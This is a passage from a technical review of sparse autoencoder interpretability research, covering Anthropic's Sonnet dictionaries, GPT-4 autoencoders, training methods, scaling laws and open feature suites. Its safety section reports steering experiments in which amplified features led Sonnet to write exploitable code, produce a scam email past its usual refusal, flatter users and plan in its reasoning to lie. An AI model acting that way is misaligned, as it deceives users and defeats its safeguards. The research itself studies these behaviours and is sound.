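Neurons in earlier layers feed into the residual stream, so the autoencoder's features might merely have duplicated those neurons. To check, Templeton and colleagues correlated the activations of a random subset of features from the 1M dictionary with those of every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the features, the most correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The features were also more interpretable, with 100 randomly chosen features scoring significantly higher on automated interpretability than 100 randomly chosen neurons.

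According to the outside critique, 0.3 is a large correlation. If N neurons were unrelated to a feature, the highest correlation over n tokens would be about √(2 ln N / n). For the critique's assumed values of some 240,000 neurons and 100,000 tokens, this is about 0.016, and its simulation gave a similar value. So neurons carry far more information about the features than chance would produce. But a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of a feature's variance, so for most features no single neuron is close to a substitute. The 18% of features above the cutoff may include some that neurons represent well.

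Feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues had seen in their one-layer model, also appeared in Sonnet. One San Francisco feature in the 1M dictionary became two in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M. The 4M and 34M dictionaries also contained some new concepts, such as a group of earthquake features that had no counterpart in the same region of the 1M dictionary.

Features with similar directions tend to have related meanings. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park beside the bridge, are close to the bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and those for tourist regions in other countries are further still. Near a feature for inner conflict, Anthropic found features for relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances and the phrase "catch-22".

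It is less clear whether a larger dictionary reliably keeps the features a smaller one found. The critique compared the safety-related features that Anthropic had listed for the 1M and 34M dictionaries and found a counterpart for only 7 of 22. One reader replied that the lists were probably incomplete and bet that some of the missing features existed but weren't listed. Settling the question would have required access to Anthropic's own tools, so it remained open.

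### Intermediate steps in a single prompt

To test whether features capture the steps of a longer inference, Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". To finish the sentence, the model has to work out where Bryant's team was located, which state that is in, and what that state's capital is.

They measured each feature's importance in two ways. *Ablation* sets the feature to zero at one token and records how the prediction changes. This measures the full effect but requires a separate run of the model for every active feature and token. *Attribution* is a cheap linear estimate of the same effect:

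attribution of feature i = fᵢ(x) × (dᵢ · g)

The vector g is the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the activation would most increase the model's score for Sacramento, the correct answer, over Albany.

The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Three of them were far from the most active, with the Lakers feature ranking 70th by activation, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd. Across this prompt and another one, ablation effect had a correlation of 0.81 with attribution but only 0.12 with activation.

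As a control, Templeton and colleagues asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Bryant and Lakers features were again the most important, but the California and Los Angeles features hardly mattered, as one would expect if the model had used them in the original prompt to find the state capital. They called the original prompt somewhat cherry-picked. When they used another wrong answer for comparison, the method sometimes picked out features for trivia questions in general, and on some other prompts it revealed no interesting intermediate steps. They suspected the relevant computation in those cases happened mostly before or after the middle layer.

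### Features related to safety

Templeton and colleagues then searched for features connected with ways a model could cause harm. With millions of features to choose from, they mostly wrote a few prompts on a subject, kept the features that were active on all of them, and discarded those that were also active on unrelated prompts. They found features for security flaws in code, bias, flattery, deception, seeking power and biological weapons, and they steered some of them:

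| Feature | Setting, relative to its maximum | Effect on Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 5 times | Wrote a program with a memory bug that attackers can exploit |
| Scam emails | 10 times | Wrote a scam email that it would normally refuse to write |
| Flattery | 5 times | Praised a user who claimed to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Secrecy | 5 times | Planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user |
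| AI assistant | −2 times | Called itself a person |

One experiment made Sonnet more truthful. When a user asks it to forget a word, Sonnet normally says that it has, although it can't forget a word that is still in the conversation. A feature for inner conflict was active just before this reply. With that feature set to twice its maximum activation, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Raising a feature for honesty had a similar effect.

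Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into these features. A vast range of human writing includes text about lies, coups and killer robots, so it would be strange if a model trained on it had no representation of them. They pointed out that knowing about lies is different from lying. When they asked Sonnet about itself, the active features included ones for ghosts, AI that threatens humanity and machines without feelings, but they cautioned that this does not show that the model has malicious goals or is conscious. They also had not shown that any of the features was useful for safety. They thought the more interesting question was when the features activate, for example whether they do so when someone tricks the model into ignoring its safety training.

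The researchers also compared steering with features to a simpler method. For seven concepts, they averaged the activations on a few examples of the concept, subtracted the average on a few counterexamples, and steered with the resulting direction. This worked about as well as the feature for two concepts and failed for the other five. However, they had chosen the seven because feature steering worked on them, and had used only a few examples for the simpler method. They acknowledged that it might do as well or better with more data, and left a rigorous comparison to later work.

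In *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) called the experiments brilliant, but the paper as a whole fell short of the predictions he had published sixteen days earlier.

### Rare concepts and the size of a complete dictionary

Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. In the 34M dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" examined which concepts get a feature, using 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. For each example, the researchers gave Sonnet a short prompt ending in the name, took the five most active features and had the model describe them. A person then judged whether any description was specifically about that example. The researchers also counted how often each name occurs in text like the autoencoder's training data.

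Common concepts were more likely to have features than rare ones. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the 34M dictionary, which had about 12 million live features, this was a little rarer than once in 12 million tokens. Rescaling the frequencies by the number of live features made the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincide.

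If the pattern continues, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. This is an extrapolation to some 85 times as many live features as the largest trained dictionary has. The reconstruction can still represent a concept that has no feature of its own, because several broader features can identify it together. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

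The rule also implies that a rare feature can easily be counted as dead. A feature that fires once in 12 million tokens has about a 43% chance of not firing in the 10-million-token sample used to identify dead features.

The size of a billion-feature dictionary can only be estimated, because Anthropic has not published the width of Sonnet's residual stream. Guesses in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* and from its readers are about 8,200 and 12,000 dimensions. A dictionary with F features has about 2FD weights, where D is the width of the residual stream. If D is 8,192, the 34M dictionary has about 550 billion weights, and one with a billion features would have about 16 trillion. If 65% of the features were dead again, a dictionary with a billion live features would need about 47 trillion weights.

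The training cost grows faster than the dictionary does. Templeton and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder may have to see each concept some fixed number of times, K, to learn a feature for it. To see a concept K times when it occurs once in F tokens takes KF tokens. Training a network takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the total is

6 × 2FD × KF = 12DKF²

With a billion features, this is about 10²³ × K operations. By the same rule, training a 70-billion-parameter language model on 10 trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10²⁴. If each feature needed more than about 43 occurrences, training the dictionary would take more compute than training the model, and the dictionary would cover only one layer. Since F is squared, reaching concepts ten times rarer would take a hundred times as much compute.

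A billion features is a plausible figure. In the July update, Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, noted that the largest dictionary has features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while Claude knows about small coffee shops and street corners there. He guessed that there are at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary had found, and compared the undiscovered ones to dark matter. In the comments on the critique, outsiders' guesses for a 70-billion-parameter model ranged from 8.5 million to around 500 million.

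All of these estimates assume that the autoencoder trains on ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether it is the frequency in Sonnet's training data or in the autoencoder's that matters, because the two datasets are so similar. If it is the autoencoder's, researchers interested in biological weapons, for example, could train on text that mentions them often and use a much smaller dictionary. One of the critique's readers had trained an autoencoder on chess data alone and reported that all of its features were about chess. This approach would make a dictionary for a chosen subject practical, but it would not help find dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

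### Limits that larger dictionaries would not remove

Templeton and colleagues thought they were far from finding all the features, even in the one layer they studied. They expected that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training Sonnet had, and concluded that the field needed far more efficient methods.

Scaling Monosemanticity also names problems unrelated to compute. There is no ground truth to compare a dictionary with, so nobody can say how much reconstruction error is worth accepting for a sparser description. The researchers tried a different sparsity penalty that improved their metrics but made the features harder to interpret, and they did not know why. This is worrying because the project chose its settings by minimising a loss. They also believed that the L1 penalty did significant harm at any compute budget because it caused feature values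 to be underestimated, a problem that later training methods addressed.

The other difficulty that *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes as fundamental is *cross-layer superposition*. Training does little to confine a concept to one layer of a language model, so several layers may each compute part of it. An autoencoder that reads the residual stream at a middle layer has access to what earlier layers contributed, but not to any part that later layers add. A larger dictionary at the same layer would not fix this.

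### What needed a large model and what needed engineering

Anthropic described the Sonnet runs as both an engineering challenge and a scientific risk, since large models behave differently from small ones.

| Finding | What it required |
|---|---|
| Intermediate steps in the Kobe Bryant prompt | A model that can combine several facts |
| Code-error and addition features | A model that understands programs fairly well |
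| Bridge feature firing on photographs | A model that accepts images |
| Steering past a refusal; the assistant feature | A model trained as an assistant that refuses some requests |
| Features clearer than neurons; feature splitting | Neither, since a one-layer model had shown both |
| Power laws for dividing compute | Many small runs, on almost any model |
| Link between a concept's frequency and dictionary size | Very large dictionaries, and a model that knows rare facts |

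The first four findings depended on what Sonnet could do and could not have come from a one-layer transformer, but they do not establish that a frontier model was necessary. Templeton and colleagues did not run the same method with the same dictionary sizes on a weaker model, so their results cannot show where between one layer and Sonnet these features first appear. Later work on open-weight models gives better evidence on this question.

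Many of these findings did not require the largest dictionary either. The code-error, addition, flattery and secrecy features, and all five from the Kobe Bryant prompt, came from the 1M dictionary. At the illustrative width of 8,192, that dictionary would have about 17 billion weights, 3% as many as the largest. The 34M dictionary mainly added finer distinctions and rarer concepts. So for the findings that come closest to supporting the frontier-access claim, model quality seems to have mattered more than autoencoder size.

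The runs still required considerable engineering. *4 Lessons From Anthropic on Scaling Interpretability* summarises a discussion in which Anthropic's researchers described the mathematics as relatively simple and the distributed computing as the real challenge. Autoencoders for small models had fitted on one graphics processor, but those for Sonnet had to be split across many. The team also had to shuffle its stored activations so that neighbouring tokens from one document did not appear together during training. At 8,192 dimensions and two bytes per number, a billion activations take up about 16 terabytes. Anthropic credited its experience of training large language models with making this engineering possible.

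Researchers were also scarce. In April 2024, Anthropic, whose own team had 17 people, estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability worldwide. A commenter on Casper's post observed that independent researchers could run some of the experiments missing from the paper but not the scaling experiment.

Part of that barrier has since come down. *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how the company modified existing software for running language models and collected 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Training a dictionary of 34 million features on those activations would still take a lot of compute.

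## 2024: Better training methods and the GPT-4 run

Anthropic's training method caused two faults in the Sonnet dictionaries. The L1 penalty made feature values too small, an error called *shrinkage*, and 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead. Between April and July 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI published three training methods that reduce both faults, and OpenAI used its method on GPT-4.

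### Why features shrink and die

When a feature is active alone, the L1 penalty lowers its value by λ/2, and any value below λ/2 becomes zero. Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey drew attention to these effects in early 2024 and proposed correcting the scale of the features after training.

Penalising the number of active features, regardless of their values, would avoid the problem but is hard to train with. Training relies on measuring how the loss responds to a tiny change in each weight, and a tiny change almost never alters the number of active features. The L1 penalty is used instead because it does respond to such changes.

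With ReLU, interference from other concepts can also push a feature slightly above zero when its own concept is absent. Lowering the feature's bias removes these false activations but reduces every true activation by the same amount.

A dead feature stays dead because it adds nothing to the reconstruction, so small changes to its weights don't affect the loss and training doesn't update them. Bricken and colleagues had to reset such features at intervals.

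### Gated units and JumpReLU

The first of the three methods came from Google DeepMind in April. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separated the decision about whether a feature is active from the estimate of its value:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(mᵢ · x + aᵢ) if gᵢ · x + cᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

The weights gᵢ and the bias cᵢ form a gate that determines whether feature i is active, and mᵢ and aᵢ set its value. To save parameters, mᵢ is a rescaled copy of gᵢ. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer shrinks the feature values. Because the gate is either open or shut, its output has no useful gradient for training. The loss therefore has an extra term that measures how well the gate's numbers, before thresholding, reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. Freezing the copy prevents these numbers,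 which the L1 penalty shrinks, from distorting the feature directions.

The researchers tested gated autoencoders on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B (2.8 billion parameters) and Gemma-7B (7 billion). Gated training takes up to 50% more compute, so they gave the ordinary autoencoders 50% more features to make the comparison fair. The gated ones still did better at every site, and at many sites they needed only half as many active features to recover the same share of the language model's loss. In blind ratings of 342 features, the gated ones scored slightly higher, but the difference could have been chance (p = 0.06).

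Shrinkage was the smaller part of the damage from the L1 penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of an ordinary autoencoder for the one-layer model and learned only a better scale and bias for each feature. This removed the shrinkage but closed little of the gap with the gated autoencoder, so the L1 penalty must also lead training to worse directions. The Sonnet features also came from L1 training, so they presumably had the same problem.

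With shared weights, a gated encoder is mathematically the same as an ordinary one whose ReLU has a jump in it. In July, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained that simpler form directly. Each feature has its own threshold θᵢ:

fᵢ(x) = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise, where zᵢ = eᵢ · x + aᵢ

L = average over x of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features) ]

If a feature with true value v occurs alone, keeping it adds λ to the loss and dropping it adds v², so the ideal threshold is √λ. Values above the threshold stay unchanged. With λ = 1, a feature with a true value of 2 stays at 2, whereas the L1 penalty would shrink it to 1.5.

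The remaining difficulty is that this loss counts active features, so it does not change when θᵢ changes by a tiny amount. Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed that the average loss does change. Slightly raising a threshold switches off the few activations just above it, and each of these lowers the sparsity penalty by λ and changes the reconstruction error. The training procedure estimates the net effect from activations within a narrow window around the threshold and moves the threshold accordingly.

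DeepMind researchers developed JumpReLU on Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of about 131,000 features. At equal L0, it reconstructed activations better than gated autoencoders and at least as well as TopK, the method OpenAI had published in June. It left few dead features, even without resetting. However, up to 0.06% of the features, or about 80, were active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and these were harder to interpret. Human raters found typical features from all three methods about equally clear. The researchers described JumpReLU as a mild improvement, and DeepMind later used it for Gemma Scope, its public suite of autoencoders.

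### TopK and the auxiliary loss

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, by Leo Gao and eight colleagues at OpenAI, removes the sparsity penalty altogether. The encoder computes a value for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

fᵢ(x) = eᵢ · (x − b) if this is among the k largest of the F values, and 0 otherwise

L₀ = ‖x − x̂‖²

A TopK autoencoder uses the usual decoder and trains only on reconstruction loss. No penalty pushes the activations down, so there is no shrinkage, and researchers can set the number of active features directly instead of searching for the λ that produces it. However, every token gets exactly k features regardless of how much there is to represent, which Gao's team thought was probably not ideal.

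For dead features, the team used two remedies. At the start of training, each feature's encoder weights point the same way as its decoder direction. The second remedy is an auxiliary loss that gives dead features something to do. Let r = x − x̂ be what the live features failed to reconstruct. The procedure picks the dead features with the largest encoder values, typically 512 of them, and lets them build a reconstruction r̂ of that remainder. The full loss is

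L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α ‖r − r̂‖²

where α is typically 1/32. A dead feature now gets a training signal pointing it towards whatever the dictionary is missing, and in time it may become useful enough to rank among the top k. The extra term adds only about 10% to the compute.

Without either remedy, up to 90% of the features in a large dictionary for GPT-2 small, an openly available model from 2019, were dead. With both, 7% of the 16 million features in the GPT-4 dictionary were dead. That left about 15 million live features, more than the 12 million in Anthropic's dictionary for Sonnet, which was about twice as large, with 34 million features.

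| Method | What decides whether a feature is active | Models used to develop it |
|---|---|---|
| Gated (April 2024) | A separate gate for each feature | A one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B |
| TopK (June 2024) | Being among the k largest | GPT-2 small, and a series of models up to GPT-4 |
| JumpReLU (July 2024) | A learned threshold for each feature | Gemma 2 9B |

Two of the three methods came from work on models that anyone could download, and OpenAI ran many of its comparisons on GPT-2 small. Wright and Sharkey had already raised the problem of shrinkage, and Glen Taggart, working in parallel with DeepMind, had found a similar improvement. So improving training did not require access to a frontier model, though it did use a lot of compute. DeepMind's automated comparison of the three methods covered 154 autoencoders, each trained on 8 billion tokens.

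### Sixteen million features on GPT-4

OpenAI trained its largest autoencoder on GPT-4's residual stream activations for 40 billion tokens, taken from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. Gao's team wanted a layer late enough to represent many concepts but not so late that it mainly predicted the next token. They cut the text into passages of only 64 tokens, which they said may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

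The run depended on the kind of engineering Anthropic had described. The team split the autoencoder into 512 parts and reported that a naive implementation could be ten times slower at this size. Because only k features are active, they also skipped the inactive ones in nearly every step except the first pass through the encoder, which reduced computation by up to a factor of six. The same method would reduce the earlier estimate for a billion-feature dictionary to about a sixth.

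Even so, the team ran out of compute before the 16-million-feature run converged. They found some features that respond to the same concept in several languages and others for technical ideas such as algebraic rings. But a large fraction of randomly chosen activations, especially in GPT-4, did not fit a single clear meaning. OpenAI released its code, a set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small and a website for browsing the GPT-4 features, though outsiders could not run those features on GPT-4.

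### The scaling law

Gao's team measured error as the share of variance that the reconstruction leaves unexplained. For autoencoders trained to convergence on GPT-4, they fitted a formula in the dictionary size F and the number of active features k. Rearranged, it reads

error(F, k) = 0.61 · k^0.26 · F^−(0.017 + 0.042 ln k) + 0.27 · k^−0.085

A larger dictionary can reduce only the first term. That term's exponent contains ln k, so extra features help more when more of them can be active at once. Doubling the dictionary cuts the term by about 11% at k = 32 and 14% at k = 128. The second term does not contain F, so no dictionary size would bring the total below it, and it falls only slowly as k rises. The formula holds only while k is small compared with the number of dimensions, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that number.

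| Active features (k) | 131,072 features | 16.8 million features | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 42% | 30% | 20% |
| 128 | 34% | 23% | 18% |

These are the formula's predictions for unexplained variance. The fit did not include the 16-million-feature run, so the middle column is an extrapolation. At k = 32, a dictionary 128 times larger removes only about a quarter of the error, and two-thirds of the remaining error would persist however large the dictionary became.

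Gao's team also fitted the lowest error for a given compute budget, without waiting for convergence. In the version of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* published at the ICLR conference in 2025, this is

error(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 · C^−0.084

where C is the training compute as a fraction of what OpenAI spent on pretraining GPT-4. The exponent is so small that halving the second term takes about 3,800 times as much compute. If the curve held all the way to C = 1, an autoencoder that cost as much as GPT-4 would still leave about 15% of the variance at one layer unexplained. The budgets on the plotted curve run from roughly a billionth to a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's, so this is a very long extrapolation.

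The floor in this second formula is 9%, about half as high as in the first, whose floor stays above 9% for every k between 32 and 512. The floor is better treated as a sign that the curves bend than as a measured quantity. An arbitrarily large autoencoder can in principle reconstruct everything, so Gao's team had not expected a floor. They guessed that activations contain some parts with little structure. When they trained autoencoders on random noise, error fell with an exponent of −0.04, against about −0.26 for GPT-2 small activations of the same width.

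The number of tokens needed for convergence on GPT-4 grew roughly as F^0.65, where F is the number of features. Total compute therefore grows roughly as F^1.65, so training ten times as many features takes about 45 times as much compute, compared with the hundred times suggested by the frequency rule from the Sonnet runs. Gao's team pointed out that this slower growth cannot last, because each feature would eventually have almost no relevant tokens to train on.

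The scaling law also changes with the language model. OpenAI had a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup, the smallest trained with about a millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. With k fixed at 32, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and each increase in dictionary size reduced their error less. Part of the effect may come from fixing k, since a stronger model probably represents more concepts on each token. Researchers rarely get to compare one method on weak and strong models under the same conditions. Those with open models of several sizes could look for the same trend, but in 2024 only OpenAI could check that it continued up to GPT-4.

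### Four measures of quality

Low error was not the goal, so *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* also proposes four other measures.

*Downstream loss* measures how much worse the language model's predictions get when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. The 16-million-feature autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss, but Gao's team considered this figure misleading because the baseline, zeroing the residual stream, is so destructive. They instead compared GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place to models trained with less compute, and found that it predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, even though the substitution affected only one layer.

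*Probe loss* tests whether the dictionary contains concepts researchers expect to find. The team collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, on subjects such as sentiment, language and occupation. For each task they trained a simple classifier on every feature separately and kept the best one. On GPT-2 small, larger dictionaries generally did better, while raising k helped up to a point and then hurt. TopK features beat ReLU features, and both beat the raw coordinates of the residual stream. On GPT-4, scores improved during training although the autoencoder was not trained on the labels, but in the largest dictionary the relevant features only began to develop after about 10 billion tokens. The test takes little compute, but it is noisy and depends on the researchers' choice of tasks.

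The third measure, *explainability*, is whether a simple rule predicts when a feature fires. Earlier automated scores favoured rules that were too broad. For a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", the explanation "the word stop" would score well even though the feature doesn't fire on most occurrences of the word. Checking for false positives with GPT-4 was too expensive, so the team used a cheaper program that describes each feature by short token patterns with wildcards. On GPT-2 small, these patterns described features best in large dictionaries with few active features. The share of activations they caught was more than 1.5 times as large for TopK features as for ReLU features, with slightly more false positives.

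The team then ran GPT-2 small with each feature's value replaced by the value its token patterns predicted. In the best case, the model predicted text better than a table of which token tends to follow which. The replacement still lost most of what the autoencoder had captured, but token patterns are a crude kind of explanation, and a better one might recover more.

*Ablation sparsity* measures how narrowly a feature affects the output. The team removed one feature at a time and recorded the change v in the score of every vocabulary token, across 16 positions starting at the one where the feature was removed. The quantity (Σ|v|)² / Σv² equals m if m scores change by equal amounts and the rest don't change. For GPT-2 small's features, it was 10–14% of the total number of scores, against 60% for a raw coordinate of the residual stream. Effects became narrower as k increased, but this trend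 stopped at k = 512, as k approached the model's 768 dimensions.

The explainability results favour a low k, while the probe and ablation results favour a higher one, so no single k is best. All four measures generally improved with dictionary size. However, the detailed results for explainability and ablation sparsity are for GPT-2 small. For a frontier model, there is much less evidence that larger dictionaries give better features than that they give lower error.

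### What the dictionaries leave out

Anthropic's Chris Olah had used "dark matter" to mean rare features that a larger dictionary would presumably find. The floor in OpenAI's curves raised the possibility that part of what autoencoders miss is something else. Engels, Smith and Tegmark investigated this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), using published autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

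For each autoencoder they fitted the matrix B that best predicts the error from the original activation:

x − x̂ ≈ Bx

They called the part of the error that Bx predicts *linear error* and the rest *nonlinear error*. If a dictionary only lacks some features, the missing part of x consists of directions that a linear map can partly pick out, so undiscovered features should show up mostly as linear error.

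The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder, and explained less as dictionaries grew. With L0 held fixed, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of the Gemma models as dictionary size increased by orders of magnitude, and fell somewhat in other layers. Larger dictionaries did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

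To test whether the two kinds of error differ, Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. These differences are in the expected direction but not large. Engels and colleagues got a stronger result by replacing the one-step encoder with a slower search for the best combination of features. This reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause of the nonlinear error.

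Nonlinear error also affects the language model's predictions. When the researchers added either kind of error back to the reconstruction, predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of the error added. If GPT-4 behaves like Gemma, some of the performance that OpenAI lost in the substitution would not come back with a larger dictionary of the same design. Nobody outside OpenAI could test this on GPT-4. The analysis that best explains the floor used open models, other people's autoencoders and a linear regression.

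### Does a lower loss mean more concepts?

Even the part of the error that falls with dictionary size can fall without the features revealing more about the model's concepts. Gao's team gave the extreme example of a dictionary with unlimited features and k = 1, which could store a separate feature for every possible activation. It would reconstruct activations perfectly but reveal nothing about those concepts.

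Some concepts may occupy a curved shape in several dimensions, called a *feature manifold*, instead of a single direction. The days of the week, for example, might lie around a circle. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small autoencoders on points from a circle. Four features were enough to cover the circle, but adding more kept lowering the loss slightly until there were dozens, each covering a shorter arc.

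An autoencoder that minimises its loss puts each additional feature wherever it reduces the average loss most. A new feature for a rare concept helps a lot on very few tokens. Another arc of a common circle helps a little on many tokens, and may win. To work out the consequences, Michaud and colleagues assumed that the i-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+a), and that the loss on a curved concept falls as m^−b when m features share it. There are two cases:

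- If b is larger than a, extra features soon stop helping on the common curves. The number of concepts found grows in proportion to the dictionary size F, and the loss falls as F^−a.
- If b is smaller than a, common curves keep absorbing features. The number of concepts found grows only as F^((1+b)/(1+a)), and the loss falls as F^−b.

The loss follows a smooth power law in both cases, so a scaling curve like OpenAI's does not show which one applies. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger would find only about five times as many concepts. In a simulation with a = 0.5 and b much smaller than a, where only the most common concept was curved, a dictionary of 100 million features found just 3 million concepts.

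Whether real dictionaries behave like this depends on the shapes inside language models, which nobody has mapped. The strongest evidence that they don't comes from the same paper. On a hollow sphere, where every point is equally far from the centre, thousands of features could keep reducing the loss. When the distance from the centre varied, as it would if a concept can be present more or less strongly, the loss stopped improving after about two features per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider the second case more realistic.

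They also looked for crowding in the Gemma Scope dictionaries. Features crowded onto one low-dimensional curve should have nearly identical directions, but few features in these dictionaries did. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 features had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, and in the one they examined closely, all of those neighbours were dead. This makes heavy crowding on simple curves unlikely in Gemma. The evidence is weaker for higher-dimensional shapes, where thousands of directions fit without coming so close together.

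The Sonnet results are also ambiguous. Templeton and colleagues had found that the rarest concepts with their own feature occur about once per F tokens, where F is the number of live features. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, that frequency falls as F^−(1+a) in the good case and as F^−(1+b) in the bad one. The observed rate, close to F^−1, fits a good case with a small a or a bad case with a small b. To tell which case holds, researchers would need a reliable estimate of a that does not come from the dictionaries. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a may match the exponent with which language models' own loss falls as the models grow, though they call this highly speculative. Published values of that exponent include 0.07, which is small enough for the good case, and 0.34, which would point to the bad one.

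## 2024–2026: Public feature suites on Gemma, Llama and Qwen

Outsiders could not run the Sonnet or GPT-4 dictionaries, because neither company released its model. From August 2024, other groups published suites (large collections of trained autoencoders) for models anyone could download.

Smaller collections already existed. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* covered every layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model. Within a day of publication, a reader found a mistake in the code for reviving dead features, though further tests showed that the autoencoders were still quite good. Nobody outside Anthropic could have caught a similar mistake in the Sonnet run.

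### Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind released the first of the big suites, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024). It consists of JumpReLU autoencoders trained on Gemma 2, Google's family of open-weight models. They cover the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer of the versions with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. With two dictionary sizes at each site, that makes 408 autoencoders. About twenty more cover other dictionary sizes, a chat version of the 9B model and three layers of the 27B model. Most come at several levels of sparsity, so the release contains more than 2,000 sets of weights.

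The Gemma suite has more than 30 million features, almost as many as the largest Sonnet dictionary. Sonnet's features all describe the model's middle layer, while Gemma's are spread over dozens of layers. Covering every layer lets researchers follow a computation through the model. Each Gemma dictionary has between 16,384 and about a million features. The smallest were trained on 4 billion tokens, the million-feature ones on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion.

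Training one autoencoder with 131,000 features on 8 billion tokens took about a day on eight of Google's older AI chips, which processed each batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds. Training autoencoders for all the sites and settings used over 20% of the compute that had gone into training GPT-3. The team also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations (a pebibyte is about 1.13 million gigabytes). It calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than computing them again. Storing them also let the team retrain autoencoders at will.

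Lieberum and colleagues judged quality mainly by how much the language model's loss rises when a reconstruction replaces the real activation. The residual-stream autoencoders did worst on this measure, although the share of variance left unexplained was about the same at all three sites. Of the kinds of text compared, the autoencoders did best on mathematics problems. They did worst on multilingual European Parliament proceedings, probably because they were trained mostly on English.

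Autoencoders trained on the base model also worked on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They raised its loss only slightly more than autoencoders trained on the chat version did, which spares outsiders a second round of training. They compared less well on explained variance, though. Lieberum and colleagues speculated that chat training adds some new features that matter little for predicting the next token. Safety researchers may care about those features, so the small rise in loss is limited reassurance.

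### Suites from a university and a non-profit

In October 2024, a group from Fudan University and other Shanghai institutes published *Llama Scope*, a suite of 256 autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. The autoencoders cover every layer and sublayer. Half have about 32,000 features each and half have about 128,000, for a total of roughly 21 million. One A100, a graphics processor (GPU) found in many university clusters, was enough to train an autoencoder, and the group did not store activations. The larger autoencoders have about 1.07 billion weights each, roughly a five-hundredth of the estimate for the largest Sonnet autoencoder.

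EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x* has 262,144 features per dictionary on the residual stream, or 64 for each dimension, and was trained on about 8.5 billion tokens of public web text. The organisation's training library, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, computes activations as they are needed, which avoids storing them but means running the language model again for every change of settings. The library can train autoencoders for every second layer of Llama 3 8B on one machine with eight GPUs. EleutherAI released an earlier set for that model before it was finished, and at one point listed only layer 24 as having trained on all 8.5 billion tokens.

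Most academic work was smaller still. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024), from the University of Milan-Bicocca and the London School of Economics, used Pythia models of up to a billion parameters and trained each autoencoder on a billion tokens. If running the language model takes compute A and training one autoencoder takes T, then covering L layers takes A + LT. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so *Group-SAE* sorted the layers into G groups and trained one autoencoder per group, which reduced the total to A + GT, a saving of up to half. On Pythia-1B, the grouped autoencoders raised the model's loss by 6.4%, compared with 8.1% for smaller dictionaries trained on every layer with the same compute.

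### Suites from companies

Goodfire, an interpretability company, built an autoencoder for a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model with 70 billion parameters. The autoencoder reads only the model's 50th layer, and an average of 121 features are active on each token. Goodfire trained it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of a million conversations between people and chatbots, whereas Anthropic had left conversations out of the training text for Sonnet's autoencoders. In April 2025, Goodfire also released autoencoders for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters.

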